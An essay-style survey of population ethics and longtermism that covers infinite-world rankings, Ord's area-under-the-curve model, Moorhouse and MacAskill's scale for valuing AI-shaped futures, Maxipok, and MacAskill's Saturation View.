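The philosopher Amanda Askell argued in 2018 that permutation invariance and strong Pareto together make a complete ordering impossible. Suppose two futures, Odd and Even, contain the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In Odd, the odd-numbered people have a welfare of 1 and the others have 0. In Even, it is the other way round.

Suppose Odd is better than Even. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns each future into the other, so by permutation invariance Even is also better than Odd, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that Even cannot be better.

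Odd and Even cannot be equally good either. Let Odd− be like Odd, except that person 1 has 0. Odd is better than Odd− by strong Pareto, so if Odd and Even were equally good, Even would also be better than Odd−. But if we leave person 1 alone and swap 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on, Even and Odd− change places. Odd− would then be better than Even, which is a contradiction. So Odd and Even are incomparable. If they are the only feasible futures, both are maximal and neither is best.

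This argument has the same form as the small-improvement argument about Observatory and Village, but Odd and Even offer exactly the same good. Broome objected that incomparability between populations that differ only in size is arbitrary. The same objection could be made here, but this incomparability follows from two conditions that are hard to give up, rather than from a chosen range of critical levels.

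Goodman and Lederman use a rule called the sum of differences to show how much a ranking that meets both conditions can still compare. We subtract each person's welfare in B from their welfare in A and add up the results. A is better if the sum is positive, whether finite or infinite, in whatever order we add. If the same people live in Conservation and Depletion, subtracting their welfare in Depletion from their welfare in Conservation gives −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, so Conservation is better. For Odd and Even, the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Their sum depends on the order, so the rule doesn't rank the two.

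Goodman and Lederman prove that if there are only two welfare levels, no transitive relation satisfying strong Pareto and permutation invariance can rank a pair of futures that the sum of differences leaves unranked. To prove the same for futures that each contain finitely many different levels, they need one more condition, quasi-independence. It requires that if future A is at least as good as future B, this stays true when we mix both with the same third future in the same proportions, person by person.

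The extra condition can make two futures incomparable even when one seems better. Let Double Odd be like Odd, but with the happy people at 2. It seems better than Even, where equally many people are at 1. Suppose it is at least as good as Even. Mixing Double Odd half and half with Odd gives 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0, …, and mixing Even half and half with Odd gives everyone 0.5. The first mixture must then be at least as good as the second. Rearranging people doesn't change the second mixture, so the first must remain at least as good if we rearrange it so that only every fourth person has 1.5 and the rest have 0. We can do this in four ways, with each person having 1.5 in exactly one of them. Averaging the four gives everyone 0.375, which would have to be at least as good as 0.5 for everyone. That contradicts strong Pareto. A similar argument shows that Even isn't at least as good as Double Odd, so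 the two are incomparable.

Some people will see this as a reason to reject quasi-independence. Goodman and Lederman show that without it, another relation does rank Double Odd above Even. They also note that the condition excludes some egalitarian views, and that the sum of differences is no longer the most decisive relation when a future can contain infinitely many different levels. Suppose one future has infinitely many people at 1, and another has a separate group of people at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of differences doesn't rank these futures, because both groups have infinite totals, but a relation that satisfies all three conditions ranks the first future higher.

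### Putting people in order

Cases like Double Odd and Even would be common if the future had no end. Almost any large decision affects who meets whom and when, and so who is born. After a century or two, Conservation and Depletion would have no people in common. If we count the welfare of people who never exist as 0, infinitely many people gain 2 from Conservation and infinitely many others lose 1, so the sum of differences cannot rank the two. Askell concluded that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, and Jonsson points out that these include pairs as simple as Conservation and Depletion.

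Jonsson replies by comparing positions instead of particular people, matching the person born at a given time in one future with whoever is born at that time in the other. He defends this with Parfit's No Difference View, according to which it should not matter morally that a choice changes who will exist. Every position after the second then has a welfare of 2 in Conservation and 1 in Depletion, so Conservation is better. Hayden Wilkinson's 2021 proposal also adds up welfare in an order, but bases that order on people's locations in both space and time.

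Jonsson argues against comparing futures by the total welfare in each period, regardless of whose it is. In Jonsson's example, one person is born in each period and lives for two. The first person has −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Everyone has a life worth living, but the totals for successive periods are −2, −4, −16, −64 and so on, so by this method the world is worse than one in which everyone always has 0. Matching people by time of birth avoids this result because it compares whole lives.

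But it can conflict with strong Pareto if the same people are born at different times in different histories. For example, in one history with no beginning, the person born in century k has a welfare of k. In a second history, each of these people has one more unit of welfare but is born two centuries later. Everyone is better off in the second history, yet the person born in any given century has one unit less than the person born in that century in the first.

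A planner may be able to accept this drawback. All the futures open to us begin now, and their generations arrive in a definite order, so matching people by time of birth isn't arbitrary. This justification is weaker for someone comparing whole infinite universes with no common starting point. Matching by position also leaves some futures unranked, because their running totals can keep overtaking each other for ever.

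### Can an infinitely good world be surpassed?

An infinitely good world may seem impossible to improve. Nevin Climenhaga made an argument of this kind in 2018. As Rubio presents it, the argument assumes that God will never stop creating people, and that each of them will eventually enjoy a union with God that is infinitely more valuable than any other experience. A better world would then have to keep everything ours contains and either improve some of it or add more good things.

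Climenhaga thinks it is at best unclear whether God could add more people. There may already be as many people as there could be. If the future is open, there may also be no fact about who will exist, and so no fact about which worlds contain all of those people and more. Climenhaga also argues that God cannot improve anyone's life, because each life is already infinitely valuable. Climenhaga concludes that no world is better than ours, though some may be equally good or incomparable. In the terms used here, our world would be maximal but not necessarily best.

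Rubio rejects every step. He compares two worlds by adding up the differences in each person's welfare, counting absent people as 0, so he never has to give a world a total value. In a world with infinitely many people at 10, removing one person and adding two new people at 10 means a loss of 10 and a gain of 20, so the new world is better by this method. Yet it does not contain everyone from the old world, nobody's life has improved, and by Cantor's measure the number of people is the same.

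He also thinks God could have added people to our world. However the future turns out, it will be one complete history with a definite number of people, even if there is no last person, just as there is a definite number of real numbers although there is no last one. Whatever that number is, there could have been more people. Some possible people will never exist, such as anyone who would have come from a particular sperm and egg that never met. God could have created one of them in addition to everyone who will ever exist.

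To show that an infinitely valuable life can be improved, Rubio describes Clarence, who has such a life and eats a middling strawberry on his first birthday. In another world, God makes the same strawberry taste delicious, with no later effects. If we compare the two lives experience by experience, the infinitely valuable part cancels out and they differ only in how the strawberry tastes, so the second world is better by the Pareto principle.

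This seems right, and it doesn't require any controversial way of comparing infinities, since the worlds differ in only one moment of one life. Climenhaga treats an infinite total as one that can't be improved on, but it may only mean that totals are the wrong way to compare such worlds. Someone who believes in a best world could still deny that the strawberry could change while everything else stayed the same.

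### If the feasible future is finite

None of these impossibility results applies to futures with finitely many people. A rearrangement can then move only finitely many welfare levels, so full anonymity and finite anonymity are the same condition. For a fixed population, ranking futures by total welfare satisfies this condition, strong Pareto and permutation invariance. Rubio notes that the sum of differences gives the same results as simple addition in these cases. The mere addition paradox remains, because it concerns finite populations of different sizes.

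The universe may contain infinitely many people whom we can never affect. Their welfare is the same whatever we do, so it doesn't change how one trajectory compares with another. If our choices affect only finitely many people, we can rank trajectories by adding up the differences in those people's welfare, even though every possible world has an infinite population.

Perhaps every feasible future ends, but for each one there is a longer feasible future. Each then has a finite total value, so we can rank them, but if a longer future is always better, none of them is best.

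A planner who is unsure whether the future must end faces a harder problem. Suppose two policies each have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an endless future, with different people in each case. If those endless futures are incomparable, the difference in expected value between the policies is undefined, no matter how much better one policy is in the other 999,999 cases. If we instead rank the endless futures by order of birth, the welfare gained by choosing Conservation over Depletion is infinite, and a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. To avoid both results, the planner would have to be certain that the future is finite, ignore very small probabilities, or stop treating value as growing without limit as people are added.

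## Measuring AI futures against the best feasible future

A planner can avoid infinite totals by considering only futures that end. The philosopher Toby Ord does this in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). He draws each trajectory as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and humanity's value at each moment as the height. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals the average height multiplied by the duration.

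### The area under the curve

If one future has a value of 10 per century for 1,000 centuries and another has a value of 2 per century for 10,000 centuries, their total values are 10,000 and 20,000. So the second future is better in this model, although each of its centuries is worse.

To use the model, we have to be able to measure value at least roughly and add it up. Each moment must also contribute its own amount, whatever happens at other times. This second requirement excludes theories that rank futures by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, because what one century adds to that average depends on how many people live in the others. Ord gives later moments the same weight as earlier ones, so a rise from misery to happiness is worth as much as the same history in reverse. Someone who thinks it matters whether things are getting better or worse can't use the model.

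Other things being equal, a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times better, so there is again no best future if a longer one is always feasible. A fixed end date and a limit on the height of the curve would bound the area under it, but there would still be no best curve if civilisation starts at today's level and could always rise slightly faster.

Even if every future must end, its expected duration can still be infinite. Suppose the future has a 1/2 chance of lasting 2 centuries, a 1/4 chance of lasting 4, a 1/8 chance of lasting 8, and so on. It is certain to end, but each possibility adds 1 century to the expected duration, which is therefore infinite. Ord acknowledges this problem and hopes to solve it with a number system that includes infinite numbers of different sizes.

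He mainly uses the model to compare changes to a trajectory, which does not require a best trajectory. Suppose humanity's value is 1 unit a year now and will be 10 units a year at the end. If we reach every later stage a year sooner and the end comes at a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, we gain about 9 units, because a year at the final level replaces a year at today's level. If the end also comes a year sooner, perhaps because a dangerous technology causes it, we lose about 1 unit. Neither figure depends on how long the future lasts, whereas preventing extinction saves all the value of the remaining future.

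In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that our ignorance about how humanity will end undermines the case for faster progress. In an online discussion of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he accepts that advancing AI might advance roughly everything else. He still thinks it is easier to reduce existential risk by 0.0001% than to bring AI forward by a year.

### A scale from zero to one

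Ord's areas have no particular unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill choose one by giving extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They assume that the ranking of gambles is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions.

- Independence: if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

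John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking meets all four conditions, we can give each future a number so that better gambles always have higher expected values. Once we choose which futures get 0 and 1, the ranking fixes all the other numbers.

We find the value of a future by comparing it with gambles between the best feasible future, which has a value of 1, and extinction, which has a value of 0. Imagine a peaceful civilisation called Harbour that stays in the solar system and leaves most of its work to AI. Suppose someone judges that a guarantee of Harbour is better than a 20% chance of the best feasible future, worse than a 40% chance and as good as a 30% chance. The gamble with the 30% chance has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so Harbour has a value of 0.3.

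Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5, and a eutopia if it is above 0.9. A 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is therefore worth more than 0.54, which is better than any guaranteed future that is not mostly great. They admit that this is hard to accept when the guaranteed future seems wonderful, as Harbour does. They add that taking the gamble could be wrong even if it is better, for instance because it risks other people's lives.

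### Why few futures might come near the top

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that unless people seriously try to bring about the best outcome, only a narrow range of likely futures would be mostly great. A rich and free society could still lose most of the value available to it through a single mistake. For example, it might treat conscious AI systems as property. Or, if knowledge and friendship matter more than bliss, it might fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but have neither.

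A flourishing future could fall far short of the best feasible one just because it is smaller. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a flourishing civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

One flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future with the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product of its scores is only 0.021.

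In their toy model, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Their expected average is 0.5 however many factors there are, but each extra factor halves their expected product. The table gives results for five factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the mean and the 75th and 99.9th percentiles, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

| Future | Product of the five factors | Share of the 99.99th percentile |
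|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 1.5% |
| Mean | 0.031 | 5% |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 5% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 74% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 100% |

This example uses the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, but the general definition uses the 99.99th. About 0.6% of futures in the model are mostly great under the general definition, compared with about 1.6% under the example's lower standard.

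These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one thing right might get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, the mean would be 1/6, or about 17% of the best feasible future, instead of 5%. If we averaged the factors instead of multiplying them, the mean would be 50%. The model shows how a future that looks good could fall far short of the best feasible one, but it gives no evidence that the real factors multiply or vary independently.

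### MacAskill's estimates

Even if very few possible futures are close to the best feasible one, people are more likely to reach one of them if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them. People might likewise work out what makes a future good and pursue it, or those who care most about it might bargain with everyone else.

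Such arguments changed MacAskill's mind. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and after more analysis settled on 5–10%. His estimate remains low partly because moral views that agree today may disagree later. Better health makes people happier and gives them more of what they want, so it is good both on views that value pleasure and on views that value satisfying desires. But a life designed purely for pleasure might contain hardly any desires to satisfy.

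In Forethought's Better Futures series, MacAskill considers a case where the chance of survival this century is 80% and the future, given survival, is worth 10% as much as the best feasible one. He says this is close to his own view. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would gain 20% × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 80% × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

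That ratio depends on how good the best feasible future is. If it were ten times better than MacAskill supposed, the likely futures would be worth 1% of it instead of 10%, though they themselves would be unchanged. The two gains would then be 0.002 and 0.792, and the ratio would rise from 36 to 396.

Another of his comparisons avoids this problem. He calculates that raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk. The increase makes surviving futures a quarter better, and with an 80% chance of survival, the expected gain is 20% of their current value. Eliminating the 20% risk gains the same amount, so the two are equal however good the best feasible future is. To compare two actions, we need to know how much each would change the futures we might get, and the best feasible future matters only for judging how much room for improvement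 remains.

MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving surviving futures the strongest argument against prioritizing that work. Knowing that the gap is 0.72 is not enough to estimate how much of it a year's work could close.

### Bostrom's Maxipok rule

Bostrom proposed a simpler rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which someone trying to do what is impartially best should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A planner who follows Maxipok does not have to rank the OK outcomes or identify a best one.

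But the rule may be a bad guide if some OK outcomes are much better than others. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) turns this into a precise thesis called Dichotomy. On this thesis, the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one at some high level, with little probability between them, and no action can move a future outside the clusters. If differences within each cluster are also small, almost the only way to improve the long-term future is to make the high cluster more likely.

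One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation that becomes good enough will keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations would do so. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind. A low upper limit on value could also support Dichotomy, because most surviving civilisations might then come close to that limit.

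A third argument is that the best use of resources may be far better than any other likely use. If it produces a thousand times as much value per unit of energy, a future devoted to it would be extremely good, and one that ignored it would be almost worthless by comparison. But different groups may divide up the resources. If one group puts 30% of them to the best use, and the rest produce a thousandth as much value per unit, the future achieves about 30% of the possible value. If that group had a slightly larger share, the future would be slightly better. Futures could therefore lie anywhere between the two clusters, even if uses of resources differ as sharply as the argument supposes.

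This seems a good reply unless one group is likely to control nearly everything. In that case, that group's values could determine whether the future falls in the high or the low cluster, and something like Dichotomy might be true.

### Splitting an action's impact in two

*Beyond Existential Risk* compares each action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities if someone takes the action. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes expected value by P₁K₁ − P₀K₀. We can write this change as the sum of two parts:

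(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part, the existential impact, comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second part, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

In the paper's main example, terrorists can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. We can set the value of the future without a world government at 1.

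| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding extinction | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value if humanity avoids extinction | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The net change is −0.04, so forming the government makes things worse, although Maxipok recommends it. If the risk of extinction without the government were more than 5%, forming it would be better.

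The calculation sets the value of the future without a world government at 1 and does not use the best feasible future. The figures would lead to the same choice whether the future without a world government were excellent or mediocre.

They do depend on the loss being permanent. If the government harmed only 1% of the future, the average loss would be 0.05%, and forming the government would gain about 0.0095. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that permanent effects are plausible because artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. These systems could copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals to confirm that their goals had not changed.

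Someone could defend Maxipok by counting more outcomes as catastrophes. In the discussion of Ord's chapter, MacAskill imagines a society permanently run by people who aim to satisfy preferences, when maximising pleasure would produce more value. Ord says he might count this as an existential catastrophe because it locks in a mistaken moral system. That brings some bad but survivable futures within the rule, but a loss of 5% would still fall outside it because it is not drastic. Judging whether a larger loss is drastic requires comparing what humanity achieved with what it could have achieved, so the definition of catastrophe depends on some idea of how good the future could be.

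### Finding the top of the scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future by a percentile, so their scale works even when no future is the best. For example, the possible futures might form an endless series with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and values of 1, 2, 3 and so on. No future in this series is the best, because the values have no upper bound. But the fourteenth is at the 99.99th percentile, since the chance of a better one is about 0.006%. On a scale where the fourteenth future is worth 1, the twenty-eighth is worth 2.

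The toy model of five factors has no best future either, because each factor can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, but it does have a 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition counts every future at or above the percentile as a best feasible future and gives them all a value of 1, which is a slip because some may be better than others. Giving the value 1 only to futures exactly as good as the one at the percentile would solve this.

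Moorhouse and MacAskill base the percentile on the probabilities that someone much better informed than us would assign, although even that person could not predict chaotic events. They then keep the standard fixed. If the percentile came from our own beliefs, it would move whenever we changed our minds, and anything that improved every future would also raise the standard.

Since nobody has those probabilities, nobody knows how good a future with a value of 1 would be. MacAskill thinks we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. His estimate of 5–10% is therefore the guessed value of likely futures divided by the guessed value of a future he cannot describe.

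A least upper bound could serve as the top of the scale without any probabilities. If no future reaches the bound, no gamble can offer it as a prize, but we can start by giving extinction a value of 0 and common-sense utopia a value of 1, then use gambles to value the other futures. If the values approach 4 without reaching it, we divide them all by 4, so the bound becomes 1 and common-sense utopia becomes 0.25.

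This method fails if value has no upper bound, and it can give too much weight to remote possibilities. Suppose we discovered a series of futures, with a combined probability of one in a trillion, whose values approached 4,000 on the same scale. Common-sense utopia would fall from 25% of the bound to 0.025%, even though our prospects had hardly changed. Such futures would barely affect a percentile, so a percentile is a more useful standard for planning.

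### One scale for several moral views

People who are unsure which moral view is correct need a way to combine several scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally among three views. On all three, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1.

| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no limits | 0.0001 | −1 |
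| Both good and bad have limits | 0.8 | −1 |
| Only good has a limit | 0.8 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is about 0.533. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call an "entirely arbitrary choice". We could instead assume that the difference between the worst and best feasible futures matters equally.

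The choice of scale can change which action is best. The safety-focused option described earlier will most likely lead to common-sense utopia, while the upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia but a 10% chance of dystopia. In the next table, eutopia counts as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, and extinction stays at 0.

| Difference that matters equally on every view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
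|---|---|---|
| From extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| From worst to best (set to 2) | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The safety-focused option wins on the first scale because, on the third view, dystopia is 10,000 times as bad as the best feasible future is good. The second scale shrinks all of that view's values, so the upside-focused option wins. Both rows use the same three views, the same confidence in each and the same outcome probabilities.

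Moorhouse and MacAskill object to both scales because the scales depend on the size of the universe. Astronomers began to realise in the 1920s that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On these scales, that discovery would have cut the influence of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been in decisions about effects of a known size. It would be absurd to ignore a view on which scale matters because the universe turned out to be large.

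*Beyond Existential Risk* finds it more plausible to give every view the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread across possible outcomes. The two options then come out nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. The paper also compares the views in pairs by looking for a kind of outcome that seems equally important on both, and this strongly favours the upside-focused option. It draws no firm conclusion about which method is right, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons are meaningful at all.

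The claim that the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one can be clear within a single moral view. If someone averages over several views, the percentage also depends on how they compare those views.

### When a future has no single value

The scale also assumes that any two futures or gambles can be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption and leave it for further work. They mention the philosopher Erik Carlson's result that some incomplete orderings, in which not every pair can be compared, still allow measurement on a scale with meaningful ratios. His result doesn't show that every future will have an exact value.

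Harbour had a value of 0.3 because a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future was exactly as good as a guarantee of Harbour. For someone else, Harbour might be better than any gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best feasible future, worse than any with more than a 60% chance, and incomparable with those in between. We could then say only that its value lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so we could not say whether Harbour is mostly great.

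Incomparability also makes it harder to find the 99.99th percentile, because doing so requires ranking futures from worst to best. If many of the top futures are incomparable, as Garden and Academy were, there may be no single future at that percentile.

We can still make some decisions despite this loss of precision. In the world-government case, suppose we can say only that the future under the government would be worth between 0.90 and 0.98 of the future without it. The net change is then between −0.09 and −0.01, so forming the government is worse throughout the range. If the range were 0.90 to 1.02, the net change would be between −0.09 and 0.03, and we could not use the formula to decide whether to form the government.

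## Theories that put an upper limit on value

When we say that worlds can improve without end, we may be assuming that value can grow without end. If value has an upper limit, each further improvement must eventually count for very little. There may still be no best world, because worlds could keep getting better without reaching the limit, as in the earlier series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

### A ceiling that no world reaches

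Under bounded total utilitarianism, a world's value always rises with its total welfare but never passes a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* writes this value as V = f(T), where T is total welfare and f is any strictly increasing function with an upper bound. Its example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(T) = (eᵀ − e⁻ᵀ)/(eᵀ + e⁻ᵀ). Since e⁻ᵀ is always positive, the numerator is always smaller than the denominator, so the value never reaches 1.

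Suppose that one unit of total welfare is the welfare of a trillion happy people.

| Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.99991 |

The second trillion people add about 0.2 and the third trillion only 0.03. But every extra happy person adds something, so no world is best if there could always be one more. This theory ranks worlds in the same order as ordinary total utilitarianism, so it also implies the repugnant conclusion. The ceiling changes only how much better one world is than another. This affects how the theory ranks gambles and lets some worlds come close to the ceiling.

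*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a limit is intuitive because it seems wrong to give up a guarantee of common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If we rank gambles by expected value, this intuition implies only that no future is more than 1,000 times as good as common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia could still have as little as 0.1% of the value of the best futures, so someone who defends Dichotomy by appealing to a limit needs a much lower one.

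### Why identical lives come out best

Bounded total utilitarianism also favours filling the world with copies of a single life. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill wrote after working on the idea with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, argues that almost every existing theory of population ethics does the same.

Suppose a world called Variety contains a sailor with a welfare of 10, a gardener with 9 and a composer with 8. A second world, Homogeneity, contains three exact copies of the sailor, each at 10. In a third world, the original sailor, gardener and composer are all at 10. This third world is better than Variety by the Pareto principle, because two people gain and nobody loses. It is exactly as good as Homogeneity by anonymity, because both have three people at 10. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

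Anonymity has to apply here even when the worlds being compared contain different people. Most theories that rank populations by welfare satisfy this requirement, because in these theories only welfare levels matter.

Nobody can copy a person today, but people may one day run minds on computers. A civilisation with limited energy could then search for the mind that gets the most welfare from each unit of energy and copy it as often as possible. On these theories, the best feasible future would probably consist almost entirely of such copies.

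MacAskill thinks this future would be impoverished. He argues that most people who could live for an extremely long time would choose many wonderful experiences over one perfect moment repeated forever, even if they could never get bored. He also thinks Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica of it.

In the online discussion of MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), Paolo Lammens objects that people cannot really imagine repetition without boredom. Welfare levels already include whatever people lose by living in a uniform world, so giving variety a value of its own would count that loss twice. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that variety matters in itself, but some of the intuition may remain once we set boredom aside. In his published replies to critics in *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts that people who don't share the intuition probably won't find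 the theory convincing.

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who values art, knowledge or nature for its own sake must also reject the Pareto principle in some cases. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life accepts that some of its moments will be less than perfect. The comparison with art shows that his view is no stranger than many others, but it won't persuade people who think, as *The Reified Referent* argues, that a change cannot improve the world if no individual gains from it.

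### A map of possible experiences

The Saturation View keeps Pareto and anonymity only for worlds with the same variety. It calculates a world's value in four steps.

1. Each experience has a type, which covers qualities such as joy or awe, how complex it is and what it is about, but not how good it is. The types form a map on which similar types are close together.
2. A good experience adds intensity to its own point on the map and, to a lesser extent, to nearby points. The amount is proportional to its welfare.
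3. A saturation function, φ, turns the total intensity at each point into a brightness between 0 and 1. Extra intensity always increases the brightness, but by less and less.
4. We multiply the brightness at each point by the most value that point can contribute, and add up the results over the whole map.

Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and we subtract their total. If I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experiences at a point s, and C(s) is the most value available there, the value of a world is

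V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

The integral sign means adding up over the map, and μ measures the size of the map's regions. The total of C over the whole map must be finite, because otherwise a world could keep gaining value by adding new types.

The units could be whole lives instead of experiences. MacAskill prefers experiences because a theory based on lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over helping worse-off people with ordinary ones.

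Forethought illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent types of strong experience, and the centre represents experiences that are barely good or barely bad. A strong experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A barely good experience affects only the centre. Each cell can contribute at most 1, because a cell with intensity I has a brightness of φ(I) = I/(I + 1). An intensity of 3, for example, gives a brightness of 0.75.

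An outer cell touches at most five others, so copies of one experience in an outer cell brighten at most six cells, and their value stays below 6 however many there are. A world with all the types can approach 9. The next table compares copies of a type in the middle of one side of the grid with a varied world that divides its welfare equally among the eight outer types. The copies always have 12.5% more total welfare than the varied world.

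| Total welfare of copies | Total welfare of varied world | Value of copies | Value of varied world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 54 | 48 | 5.40 | 7.45 |
| 5,400 | 4,800 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

On the smallest scale, the world of copies is better because brightness is still almost proportional to intensity, so the extra welfare counts nearly in full. On the larger scales, the varied world is better because the copies' six cells are nearly saturated. MacAskill stresses that, on his view, a second copy of a good experience adds almost as much value as the first, and the loss becomes large only with vast numbers of near-duplicates.

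A commenter, Vitalik, worries that in a world of equal, moderately good lives, the view would favour using extra resources to make one person a tycoon, because no tycoon exists there yet. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the tycoon has new kinds of experience. Raising someone's welfare does not change the type of their experiences, and when variety stays the same, greater inequality never makes a world better.

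### Whether any future reaches the maximum

No world with a finite population reaches 9 in the grid, because I/(I + 1) is below 1 for every finite intensity. Under the full theory, there is also no best finite world if another good experience is always possible.

If a civilisation instead has a fixed amount of welfare to distribute among the eight outer types, at least one distribution is best, because the possible distributions form a compact set and value varies continuously across them. This depends on the fixed amount of welfare, not on the ceiling.

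A world with infinitely many experiences might reach the maximum. If every part of the map has infinite intensity, and infinite intensity counts as a brightness of 1, the map is completely bright. MacAskill calls this a perfect world. It would be a best world, though many others could tie with it, and adding another happy person would not make it better.

MacAskill leans towards avoiding that result by using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. An extra happy person could then improve even a saturated region by an infinitely small amount. But this would mean that every world could be improved, so none would be perfect. Whether the Saturation View allows a best world therefore depends on which number system we use for intensity.

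The maximum would also be hard to approach. MacAskill points out that a future of joyful and highly varied human lives might include only a small part of the range of valuable experiences if it had no alien or AI-like forms of life. If human-like experiences account for 1% of the value available, such a future could reach at most 1% of the maximum.

### The mere addition paradox

Forethought replaces two of the judgements behind the mere addition paradox with weaker ones. The first is that making everyone happier and adding more good experiences never makes a world worse, provided the existing experiences keep their types. The second is that making a population happier on average and more equal improves it, provided the types stay the same.

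Suppose the grid starts with 10⁴⁹ experiences of each outer type, each with a welfare of 10. Its value is almost 9. Raising their welfare slightly and adding 10¹⁰⁰ experiences with a welfare of 0.001 brings the value even closer to 9. To reach the repugnant conclusion, we would then have to replace everything with barely good experiences, but this would change the types, so the weaker judgement about equality does not apply. A world with only barely good experiences has value only in the centre cell, and its total value is below 1.

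This answer relies on the assumption that barely good experiences can never contribute as much value as better ones can, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch and thinks that barely good lives might well be more varied than excellent ones.

MacAskill offers two defences. The first is that some experiences, such as creative insight, are never just barely good. The second is that the map is supposed to represent only variety worth having, and barely good experiences can't contain much of that variety because the repugnant conclusion is so hard to believe. The second defence makes the theory consistent with rejecting the repugnant conclusion but gives no independent reason to reject it.

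Even if the assumption is true of experiences, it may not be true of lives. A comment on *The Saturation View* describes lives full of complex joys and sufferings that almost cancel out, leaving each life barely worth living. MacAskill accepts that if experiences are the basic units, a large enough population of such lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones, but he does not find this version of the conclusion repugnant.

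### Infinite worlds

Because each point on the map has a limited brightness, the theory gives every infinite world a finite value without having to list people in a particular order. It can also rank some worlds that have the same infinite total. For example, infinitely many copies of one happy life are worse than the same copies plus a few happy lives of very different kinds.

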